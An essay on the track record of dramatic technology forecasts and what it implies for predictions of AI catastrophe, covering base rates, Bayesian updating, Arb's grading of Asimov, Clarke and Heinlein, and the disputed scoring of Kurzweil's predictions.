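# The track record of dramatic technology predictions and its bearing on AI catastrophe

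## The argument from failed predictions and the terms needed to test it

For about a century, people in industrial countries have heard that some new technology was about to remake society or end it. Between the two world wars, politicians and novelists expected air raids and poison gas to destroy European civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear weapons, then overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, many people have heard similar warnings about artificial intelligence. The most serious warn of *AI catastrophe*, meaning that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

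Many people who doubt warnings of AI catastrophe argue from the history of prediction. Most earlier forecasts of this sort came to nothing, they say, so this one probably will too, and the future will be fairly ordinary. Ben Landau-Taylor gives a detailed recent version of this argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). His cases include the "cobalt bomb" (a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout, an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard popularised in 1950), the fear of nuclear winter in the 1980s, the mass starvation that Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast for the 1970s, and the claim that global warming would make the planet uninhabitable. He says the public waits twenty or thirty years for a predicted apocalypse and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original case.

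In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that engineers had plenty of time to build in safeguards. He cited the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" and the slow progress in AI at the time. That rate is less informative than it looks for predictions of human extinction, because a correct one would leave no one to record it. Failed predictions of smaller disasters, such as worldwide famine or the collapse of European civilisation, are better evidence, since survivors could have recorded a correct one.

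### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument is short:

1. Most dramatic predictions about technology have failed.
2. AI catastrophe is a dramatic prediction about technology.
3. So AI catastrophe deserves a low starting probability, and people should discount the arguments for it.

The claim that most dramatic predictions have failed is historical, and testing it means collecting old predictions and grading them against what happened. The result depends heavily on which predictions are collected. Landau-Taylor's cases are the predictions of apocalypse that became famous, and every one that has come due has failed. They leave out dramatic predictions that weren't about doom, such as a prediction in 1890 that air travel would become routine. A fairer sample would use sources chosen before anyone knew how accurate their predictions were, for instance by taking everything that a writer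 such as Isaac Asimov forecast for a given year.

Even a high failure rate among dramatic predictions would not prove much, because cautious predictions also fail. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of forecasts of runaway technological growth. In 2005 Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72%, though he said he meant the figure loosely. Use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising. A second test therefore compares dramatic predictions with mundane ones about the same subjects over the same number of years. Both kinds can be wrong at the same time, since the world can change a great deal in a way that nobody predicted.

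It is also unclear whether AI belongs with the earlier cases. Landau-Taylor himself grants that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which a reader should judge apart from the general pattern. The prediction of AI catastrophe also combines two predictions, that AI will transform society and that the result will be terrible. Fisher and Severini note that whether AI will transform society is a separate question, which comes before whether the transformation will help or harm. The record of forecasts of great change bears on the first prediction, while the record of forecasts of doom bears more on the second. Someone could reasonably think that forecasters of change have done fairly well and forecasters of doom badly.

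The conclusion must be tested separately, by calculating how low a starting probability the record justifies and how much evidence it would take to overcome that low starting point.

### Terms for predictions and their grades

A *dramatic prediction* is a forecast that a technology will change life or society far more than recent trends suggest, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. A *mundane prediction* is a forecast that things will stay as they are or keep changing at about the recent rate. The economist Bryan Caplan makes one in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, where he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. Karnofsky, whose bet with Caplan runs to the end of 2044, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided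 whether the change will be good or bad.

The simplest mundane predictions are mechanical. A *no-change forecast* predicts that a quantity will stay the same, for example that unemployment next year will equal this year's. A *trend forecast* predicts that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate, so an economy that has been growing at 2% a year is predicted to grow by 2% next year.

Outside such simple cases, mundane predictions are easy to leave vague. The essayist Freddie deBoer tried to make one specific in early 2026 by offering a bet that the American economy would remain basically "normal" through February 2029. *zeshen's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the terms. deBoer wins only if every one of a long list of conditions holds, including that unemployment is no higher than 18% and real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. The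 economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, put deBoer's chances at about 60%, but expected many or all of the benchmarks to be breached within six or eight years.

The limits in that wager are wide. Growth of 35% in three years is more than 10% a year, so the American economy could grow at several times its usual pace and still count as normal. deBoer set wide limits because he did not want to lose over some disaster unrelated to AI. But a grader who gives mundane predictions that much room, and judges dramatic ones by their exact wording, will find that mundane predictions do better.

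A *hit rate* is the share of graded predictions that the grader marks correct; a forecaster with 12 hits in 20 has a hit rate of 60%. *Calibration* is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them will happen. Old predictions about technology seldom came with probabilities, so for most of them a grader can work out a hit rate but not calibration. Hit rates also don't account for difficulty, since a forecaster can score 100% by predicting only that the sun will rise each day. *Skill* measures how much better a forecaster does than a simple baseline, such as the no-change forecast.

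### Terms for reasoning from past cases

A *base rate* is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), gives the example of a founder who announces, "My startup is going to be the next Google." The base rate is tiny because, of the enormous number of startups, almost none end up anything like Google. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. Here it is all startups, though the founder might prefer to count only those whose founders had already built and sold a company.

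Taking the *outside view* means judging a case by the record of similar cases, or reasoning from a base rate. Taking the *inside view* means reasoning from the case's own details. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) introduced the terms and told the story that popularized them, which a LessWrong post reprints as *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same point. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. He thought this team was slightly below average compared with the others. The team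 ignored him and finished about eight years later.

Planners have since turned the outside view into a routine. The American Planning Association recommended in 2005 using it alongside traditional methods, according to Bent Flyvbjerg's article on forecasting for large projects, *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

Kahneman's case was easy because everybody in the room could see which past projects were comparable. Choosing comparable cases for AI is much harder. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried reference classes as different as past inventions, defective products and species that died out after humans arrived. The resulting starting probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He recommends using such numbers as a starting point for discussion and warns against treating them as conclusive.

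A *prior* is the probability a person assigns to a claim before looking at the specific evidence. A *normalcy prior* (or mundane-future prior) favours an ordinary future. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), deBoer derives his from the length of human history. If humans exist for 300,000 years and a person lives for 100, that lifetime covers about 0.03% of human history (deBoer mistakenly wrote .33%), and it would be odd for so short a span to contain the most important period. He concludes that people should treat any claim to live in such a period with "extreme skepticism".

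Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024) that this calculation works for events spread evenly over time, such as asteroid strikes, but not for inventions. Counting by economic and technical progress rather than years, he estimated a roughly 30% chance that a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution falls within a given lifetime. In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer maintained that people are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than in extraordinary ones. The two figures are for slightly different events, but they differ a thousandfold even though both writers reason from history, so there is reason to ask how a normalcy prior was derived before relying on it.

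### Bayes's rule in odds form

Bayes's rule is the standard way to combine a prior with evidence, and its simplest version uses odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, one chance for the claim against nine chances against it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule, as the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets it out, is a single multiplication:

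$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

"Posterior" means after seeing the evidence. Suppose a claim starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the evidence is five times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by five gives 5 to 9. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, as *Introduction to Bayes' rule* explains, so the posterior probability is 5/(5 + 9), or about 36%.

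Counting cases shows why this works. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, 100 are true and 900 are false, and that the evidence appears for half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, making it five times as likely when a claim is true. It then appears for 50 true claims and 90 false ones. Of those 140 claims, 50 are true, which is again about 36%.

The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1% (odds of 1 to 99), the same evidence raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of just under 5%. Reaching even odds requires a likelihood ratio of 9 from a prior of 10%, and 99 from a prior of 1%.

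The two parts of the sceptics' conclusion affect different terms in this calculation. Starting low means choosing small prior odds. Discounting the arguments means using a smaller likelihood ratio, which needs a separate justification. Landau-Taylor offers one, arguing that there is great popular and political demand for stories of technological doom, so such stories win acceptance even when their reasoning has large holes. If he is right, persuasive-looking cases for catastrophe will circulate whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so the mere existence of one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds. An experimental result is not weakened in this way unless people also run or report experiments selectively.

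Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. Alexander imagines a newborn whose prior probability of having been born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, and who then sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward window. The newborn should drop the 0.05% estimate at once. Karnofsky has a related worry about refusing to believe anything that sounds wild. Presumably some people, at some time, do live in the most important century, and a habit that would reliably lead them to deny it is dangerous. In Bayesian terms, people with this habit have set their prior so low that no evidence they could realistically obtain would shift it.

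### What becomes possible, when, and with what effect

A prediction about technology can concern what will become possible, when it will arrive, or what it will do to society. Forecasters often combine these in one sentence, and they can be right about one and wrong about another.

Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told the House of Commons in a 1932 debate on disarmament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more than any other force to bring this about. People who shared his fear were largely right about what aircraft would be able to do, and bombers went on to strike London, Dresden and Tokyo. They were wrong about the effect. By Palladium's figures, the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the seventeenth-century Thirty Years' War, and probably less than a tenth of the war's deaths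 came from new weapons such as tanks and aircraft. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more inhabitants than before the war within about a decade. A grader who treats Baldwin's warning as a single prediction has to mark it wrong, and so gives no credit for the part about bombing, which his contemporaries had good reason to take seriously.

Electricity's productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear in the statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, according to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Factory owners gained little from installing electric power until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers. Someone who predicted in the 1880s that electricity would transform manufacturing by 1900 would have been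 right about what the technology could do and the effect it would have, but wrong about the date.

Landau-Taylor thinks that predictions of doom also usually get the timing wrong, because forecasters show that a disaster is possible in principle and then jump to the claim that it is near. If he is right, many of the failures on his list are weaker evidence than they seem, because a missed date does not show that the predicted event will never happen. Nuclear war, for example, is still possible even though the predicted dates have passed. Some of the predicted events plainly will not happen as described, though. Food and metals have become more abundant since the 1970s, which counts against the mechanism that Ehrlich and others proposed as well as their dates.

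Narayanan and Kapoor apply the lesson of electricity to AI. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and adopting those products. They expect each to move at its own pace, with the effects on society taking decades even if the methods improve very fast. Their argument covers risks as well as benefits because they think both come mainly from putting AI to use. Someone who fears that a system could escape human control while its developers are still testing it will not accept that premise, so the slow spread of electricity through factories will do little to reassure them.

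## Collecting predictions without picking winners: Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

People tend to remember predictions that were strikingly right or comically wrong, and a few of either kind can support almost any opinion of forecasters. An article in Big Issue has one of each. Isaac Asimov wrote a story in which no one would ever climb Everest, and it appeared seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit. Arthur C. Clarke told the BBC in 1964 that he was "perfectly serious" in suggesting that brain surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on distant patients. These two examples are not enough to tell how often either man was right.

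Journalists can be just as selective with a whole essay. In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, published in the New York Times, Asimov (1964) described what a fair might show fifty years later. For the anniversary, the BBC's *World's Fair* (2014) picked out things he had foreseen and called his crystal ball "shockingly clear". A Scientific American (2014) review of the same essay opened by saying that predictions about technology's future are "almost always doomed", and its first example was a film, *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

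Checking only famous forecasters can also make luck look like skill. If 1,000 people each make five predictions, each with an even chance of coming true, about 31 will get all five right by luck. If those 31 become famous for it, anyone who checks the records of famous forecasters will find perfect scores with no skill behind them. Landau-Taylor's list of famous apocalypses that never came has the opposite bias.

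### Why these three writers

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against looking only at people who are famous for getting some big things right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, often faced this challenge when he argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. In 2022 he commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to investigate. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky explains that he wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI and had probably thought about them with some care, but who were not famous for being right.

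Karnofsky settled on Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They were famous because readers enjoyed their stories, so Arb graded only their nonfiction. Karnofsky says he vaguely remembered the phrase, searched for it and took the names that came up. He first looked briefly at their predictions to see whether they were relevant, and found a few articles listing good and bad examples. He adds that he had not tried the same exercise on anyone else and then discarded the result.

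Choosing the Big Three of science fiction is much better than picking celebrated prophets, but it may not remove the selection bias entirely. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that writers join the Big Three decades after their main work, and that a novelist whose imagined futures had come to look ridiculous might not have been included. Heinlein's poor results suggest that this filter, if it exists, is weak. Membership is not entirely settled either, since at least one science fiction writer names A. E. van Vogt as the third member in place of Clarke. Another commenter objected that Asimov was a well-known futurologist as well as a novelist, and doubted that anyone else from the 1960s had a better record. This objection limits what the study can show, because all three writers spent much of their lives thinking about future technology, and an average clever person might do worse.

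### From 475 files to a list of grades

Arb collected 475 digital files of books, essays and interviews, covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction. Its researchers searched the text for wording typical of predictions and also looked through it by hand. They dropped predictions unrelated to technology and hired contractors to help score the hundreds that remained. The project took about eight weeks.

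The graders gave each prediction a 2 if it was unambiguously right, a 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and a 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. They also recorded whether the prediction concerned what technology could do, how technology would interact with the economy, or how technology would interact with culture. They rated its difficulty from 1 to 5 by how far it departed from what people believed when the author made it. A 1 was general knowledge, a 2 was expert consensus, and a 3 was speculative but in line with the trend. A 4 went beyond the trend or was "oddly detailed", and a 5 was prescient, with no trend to go on.

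Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally gave these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions, which made grading possible but could also create errors. One LessWrong commenter was surprised that Asimov had apparently predicted in 1990 that there would be permanent cities in space within ten years. Arb's data collector rechecked the book and found that most of its predictions concerned the year 2000, but this passage gave no date more precise than the year 3000. He moved the entry to the list of predictions that nobody can grade yet.

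Arb did not record how confident the writers were. Karnofsky had not asked for this, because he cared more about whether they could make surprising predictions that came true than whether they understood their own uncertainty.

### The results

Karnofsky counted only predictions for at least 30 years ahead, which excluded very few. That left 458, of which 171 were right, 218 were wrong and 69 were ambiguous or near misses. He calculated hit rates as the share of right predictions among those that were either right or wrong, and the table below does the same. Its third row is the first row minus the second.

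| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| What technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Technology with the economy or culture | 12 of 37 (32%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5, about what technology could do, with a definite date | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
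| Ambiguous or near miss (left out of the first row) | 14 | 48 | 7 |

In his text, Karnofsky puts Heinlein "closer to 35%", slightly above the 32% in his table. Across all three writers, 56% of the predictions that Arb marked right or wrong were wrong, so "most predictions fail" is only narrowly true of this collection.

All three were better at predicting what technology could do than how it would interact with the economy or culture. Together, they were right about half the time on the first (110 of 216) and about a third of the time on the second (61 of 173). Similarly, according to the subtitle of the Scientific American review of Asimov's essay, the future of technology was relatively easy to foresee, but human nature wasn't. Anyone forecasting an AI catastrophe has to be right about both, so the overall hit rate may overstate how reliable such forecasts are.

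The difficulty ratings need more caution. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on predictions rated 4 or 5 than on the rest, although harder predictions should fail more often. They may have been at their best when they were boldest. But the raters were estimating difficulty decades later, when they could know the outcomes, and a correct prediction looks more "prescient" than an equally bold one that failed. Heinlein's results don't fit that explanation, since 16 of his 17 difficult predictions were wrong. The strictest category, in the fifth row, has too few predictions to support firm conclusions. Changing one of Asimov's five hits there to a miss would lower his rate from 83% to 67%.

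### How individual predictions earned their grades

Asimov's screen telephone is among the best hits in the collection. In 1964 he predicted that people would see as well as hear the person they telephoned, that the screen would also serve for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books", and that satellites would let a caller dial any spot on earth directly (quoted in City Reliquary's *Further Study*). Arb marked the statement about documents and books right, and it met the tests for the strictest category. Karnofsky thought it would have been impressive even in 2004.

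How impressive Asimov's prediction looks depends on how a grader divides the passage. The BBC noted that the 1964 fair already had a video telephone on show, so predicting that callers would see each other was a small step from a working exhibit. Using the same screen to read books was much less obvious. A grader who took the whole passage as one prediction would give Asimov one hit of middling difficulty, while a grader who divided it up would give him several, some easy and some hard.

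In the same essay, Asimov wrote that transparent cubes for three-dimensional viewing would be "making their appearance", and that a popular exhibit at the 2014 fair would show life-size ballet in one. Arb marked this wrong. A LessWrong commenter thought it deserved a 1, because shops were selling 3D televisions around 2014. Arb's data collector replied that Asimov meant a display people could walk around and view from every side, which 3D televisions don't offer. Other commenters answered that such displays had existed for decades, and that a virtual reality headset on sale to developers in 2014 could show a life-size dancer. Asimov had the capability roughly right, but people bought a different product and the fair never took place, so the grade depends on which of these the grader considers essential.

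Arb changed its grade in a third case. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net, run by a "multiple electronic 'brain'", would control all aircraft. Arb had marked this right (a score of 2), apparently because of autopilots and an American military command post. A commenter pointed out that Heinlein meant central control by computer, which does not exist. The data collector agreed, changed the grade to ambiguous (1) and paid the commenter $10 under Arb's standing offer to reward corrections. The commenter still thought the prediction a complete miss (0), and there is a good case for that grade.

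The same commenter had also complained that one grade was too harsh. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and Arb marked him wrong even though Sputnik flew eight years later. The data collector explained that the line originally accompanied a story about an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon, so Heinlein had mass travel in mind. The sentence can't be graded properly without that context, and after looking up the book the commenter conceded that it favoured this reading.

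### Would another grader agree?

Disagreements like these are common when people grade old forecasts. In a review published by Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser describes a panel of experts who graded a well-known set of forecasts for the year 2000 and differed greatly on how many had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

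In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried language models as a second scorer, to see whether they could extract and score predictions cheaply enough to make many more track records worth checking. Spicer gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both now long superseded, an article that Asimov had written for the Toronto Star and asked for every prediction related to technology. Extraction was unstable. From the same article, GPT-4o produced between 6 and 17 predictions, even with its settings fixed to reduce random variation, and o1 between 12 and 17.

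In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model listed 15 predictions and Arb listed 14. Ten of Arb's matched something on the model's list, and seven of those ten received the same grade. The four the model missed were falling fertility, government policies to discourage births, a space station and a return to the Moon "in force". Spicer suspects the model did not count the first two as technology and merged the other two into broader predictions about space. The model had no predictions that Arb lacked, but it split several of Arb's entries into more than one.

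Agreement on seven out of ten is better than chance. Two graders who assigned grades at random, in the proportions Arb gave Asimov overall, would agree about 36% of the time. But with only ten cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's generally harsher grades closer to Arb's. The trial therefore tests whether a model can learn to imitate Arb's standard, and provides little independent evidence that the standard is right. The unstable extraction is more worrying, because a hit rate depends on how many predictions a grader finds as well as how the grader marks them.

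### Is the record "fine"?

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, summed up Arb's study by saying that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky reached much the same view. He found Asimov quite impressive, Heinlein unserious and Clarke somewhere in between. He thought the three together could be called mediocre, but not hopeless or a warning to everyone who tries to predict the long-run future. He admitted having no clear benchmark for "fine", and gave examples so that readers could disagree.

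A hit rate near one half is more impressive for Asimov's predictions than it would be for coin tosses, because in 1964 he could have written countless things about telephones, most of which would have been false.

Many of the hits were mundane, which is a bigger difficulty for the argument about *dramatic* predictions. Asimov was right that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Clarke was right in 1950 that the first reconnaissance of the planets would use orbiting rockets, perhaps uncrewed, that did not attempt a landing. Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress wouldn't be too exciting, and that Heinlein scored by ruling out time travel. Heinlein also predicted that there would be no human extinction and no end to war. He wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that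 medicine would conquer it. The misses include many of the dramatic claims, such as Clarke's predictions of robot explorers all over Mars by 1983 and huge factories extracting metals from seawater with fusion power. The hit rate for dramatic predictions alone might well be lower than the figures in the table, but it can't be calculated from the difficulty ratings, because a prediction could earn a 4 merely for being detailed.

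Karnofsky still concluded that forecasts of transformative AI should be taken seriously, even if they were no better than Asimov's or might be as bad as Heinlein's. He argued that the three writers were guessing casually, while people forecasting transformative AI have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours weighing arguments and trained themselves to state probabilities.

Some commenters on LessWrong doubted the comparison. One thought the AI forecasts might be worse than the Big Three's because the forecasters wanted to look respectable as well as be accurate. Arb's data collector thought that pressure was fairly small, and noted that the three writers had a strong incentive of their own to be entertaining. Another commenter found the claims Karnofsky was defending, such as AI that does science much faster than people, far wilder than anything in the examples. That objection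 is hard to answer from Arb's data, because a 50% record on predictions like screen telephones and Mars probes does not mean that a much bigger claim has a 50% chance of coming true. The record does count against the idea that long-range technological forecasts almost never come true.

Later in 2022 the programmer Dan Luu published a long criticism accusing Karnofsky of "rounding up", first by leaving near misses out of the calculation. Luu argued that they should count as misses. Arb's middle grade mixes near misses with ambiguous cases, which Luu would also leave out, but counting all 69 predictions in that grade as wrong gives minimum hit rates of 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Luu accepted that the three would still score well above the professional futurists in his own survey. The forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises that survey,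 which found hit rates of 10% or less wherever the predictions were specific enough to score.

His other complaint was that some of the hits weren't really predictions. One was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Another was only that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" find full use, which nothing could prove false. The third was that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent, which was already happening. Luu would have refused to grade the first two and gave the third as an example of just expecting a trend to continue. If a strict grader struck out a third of the 171 hits and still counted every near miss as wrong, the combined rate would fall to about 28%. But Luu's examples were all hits, and a strict grader would also remove vague statements that Arb had marked wrong. That would push the rate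 back up, so the net effect is unclear without regrading the whole collection.

Arb's data collector had already conceded part of this on LessWrong, agreeing that most entries were far from the cleanly worded questions that forecasters use today. Luu concluded that it was wrong to use grades for such vague statements to support confidence in precise modern forecasts. That seems right, but if the grades are too loose to show that futurists did fine, they are also a poor basis for saying how badly futurists did.

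A commenter on *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* objected that old failures should barely change people's view of a careful modern forecast, since a reader with enough relevant knowledge can judge the forecast directly. This assumes that such readers judge well, but Kahneman's curriculum team misjudged its own project despite knowing it well. The LessWrong reply *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* makes a better objection to treating anything short of "true" as false, which is that a 1960 forecast for 2010 that comes true in 2011 is a very different miss from one for 1965 that still has not come true.

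## Deciding what counts as correct: Kurzweil's record graded from 7% to 86%

Counting near misses as wrong lowered the hit rates of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein by between 4 and 9 percentage points. The choice of grader changes Ray Kurzweil's hit rate far more. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He marked 115 (78%) entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two, for a total of 127 (86%). He called 17 of the other 20 partially correct and 3 wrong. Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions and found that 7% were right.

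The 7% and 86% grades cover different sets of predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% figure in an article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as support, so Luu graded that list. More than half of its entries are for 2019, not 2009, and some come from an earlier book. Luu found 59 entries clear enough to grade and marked 4 of them right, or 7%. Including a few arguable cases would raise the score to 7 out of 62, or 11%. Some of the gap between 7% and 86% is therefore due to Luu grading predictions for later dates.

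Even the number of predictions in a book depends on who is counting. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, examined Kurzweil's claims in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and judged 102 of them correct, or 94%. By October he counted 147. Independent graders later divided the same material into 172 statements.

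### Four predictions, graded strictly and charitably

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes, and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" such as rings and earrings. He marked this correct. His evidence included iPods worn as pins, computers in hearing aids, and a jacket with hidden pockets for gadgets. Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum that nobody would have disagreed if the sentence had stopped at "sizes and shapes". A strict grader would mark the whole sentence wrong because few people wore computers in their earrings, while a grader who split it in two would count one hit and one miss.

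Splitting a prediction into separately graded statements can help or hurt a forecaster. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a LessWrong post, a volunteer who graded these separately reported marking the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. Splitting hurts a forecaster when several statements depend on one mistaken idea, because the same error is counted several times.

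Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which have circuits stacked in layers, would be "commonly used" by 2009. He later defended this by saying that most image sensors were built that way. Rennie called such chips a niche product and cited a 2008 market study's forecast that they would reach about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. The verdict depends on whether "commonly" means that most of the industry uses them or only that an engineer wouldn't be surprised to find one. Both are normal uses of the word, and a percentage in the original prediction would have made clear which he meant.

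Kurzweil read some other words much more loosely. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct by counting the printer and other devices on a person's desk, and added that multicore processors would soon take the total past a dozen. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a multicore processor is still one computer.

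**Displays in eyeglasses.** Kurzweil predicted computer displays that would project images straight into the eye. He counted this as correct because some military units had them and Japanese companies were making them, and he noted that he had never said they would be common. Luu marked a similar entry wrong because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999. Luu's stricter grade is better, because if a few specialised users are enough, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil published it.

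Kurzweil predicted that the top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009. In 2010, IBM was building one that fast and planned to start it up in 2012. The prediction was wrong if held to its date. Kurzweil considered it only a few years off, and argued that his critics had expected his predictions to be wrong by decades or centuries.

That is a fair answer to someone who said a thing would never happen, but a weaker one from Kurzweil, who says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. Rennie noted that a company could have been in trouble if it had launched products in the 1990s or 2000s that relied on self-driving cars or instant speech translation, even if both arrived eventually.

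The 12 late predictions that Kurzweil counted as "essentially correct" added only 8 percentage points to his score, though. Without them he still gave himself 78%, far above what anyone else has given him. The difference comes mostly from how generously he read the predictions' wording.

### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, organised the two largest independent assessments. To assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, he recruited nine volunteers, gave each a list of the 172 statements in random order, and asked them to work down it as far as they liked. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports the results. For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong divided the text into 105 statements, and 34 people returned grades.

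| Share of all grades given | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |
| Number of grades | 531 | 3,078 |

Grades for the 2009 predictions split almost evenly, with 42% on the true side and 46% on the false side. For the 2019 predictions, only 24% of grades were on the true side and about half were outright false.

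The longer horizon is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the grading rules also changed. The first group counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, because Armstrong thought Kurzweil had forced many of his forecasts into a ten-year format. The second group, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, could allow no extra time and had to judge whether each statement was true in 2019, ignoring any effects of COVID-19. Assessors in this group also had to disregard difficulty, so "People will breath oxygen" would count as true.

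The table also shows that the same grades can produce different scores depending on how they are counted. For 2009, Kurzweil scores 27% if only "true" counts, 42% if "weakly true" also counts, and 48% if the undecided grades are then left out. The same three methods give him 12%, 24% and 27% for 2019, and all six scores are far below 86%.

The 2009 figures rest on only about three grades per statement, and nearly a third of the grades came from one volunteer who graded all 172 statements. Giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, with 30% of grades on the true side and 57% on the false side. Armstrong and colleagues gave this result less weight because the exercise was neither blinded nor randomised. Still, two groups reading the same predictions differed by 12 points, so both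 scores are approximate.

Individual assessors also disagreed. On the five-point scale used for 2019, the standard deviation, which measures how widely grades spread, averaged 0.97 across the 105 statements. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if assessors used all five grades equally, and 2 if half said "true" and half said "false". It was highest, at 1.7, for the statement that computation is everywhere and so a student's lack of a computer is rarely an issue. Assessors may have disagreed about what "everywhere" and "rarely" meant, or about which students Kurzweil had in mind.

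The graders agreed completely on only five statements, and marked all five false. These were about virtual presence: phone calls with three-dimensional images, projections that people mistake for someone physically in the room, convincing artificial touch, and two statements about using such technology for medical examinations and sex. Kurzweil was badly wrong about virtual reality, and because of how the text was divided into statements, this error counted against him at least five times.

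Luu thinks the 2019 results are worse than they look. Karnofsky had used Armstrong's assessments to place Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objected that adding up all the grades doesn't show what share of the predictions was true, especially because assessors could skip statements. He averaged the grades for each statement, rounded to the nearest point on the scale, and found that only 3 of the 105 statements were rated true.

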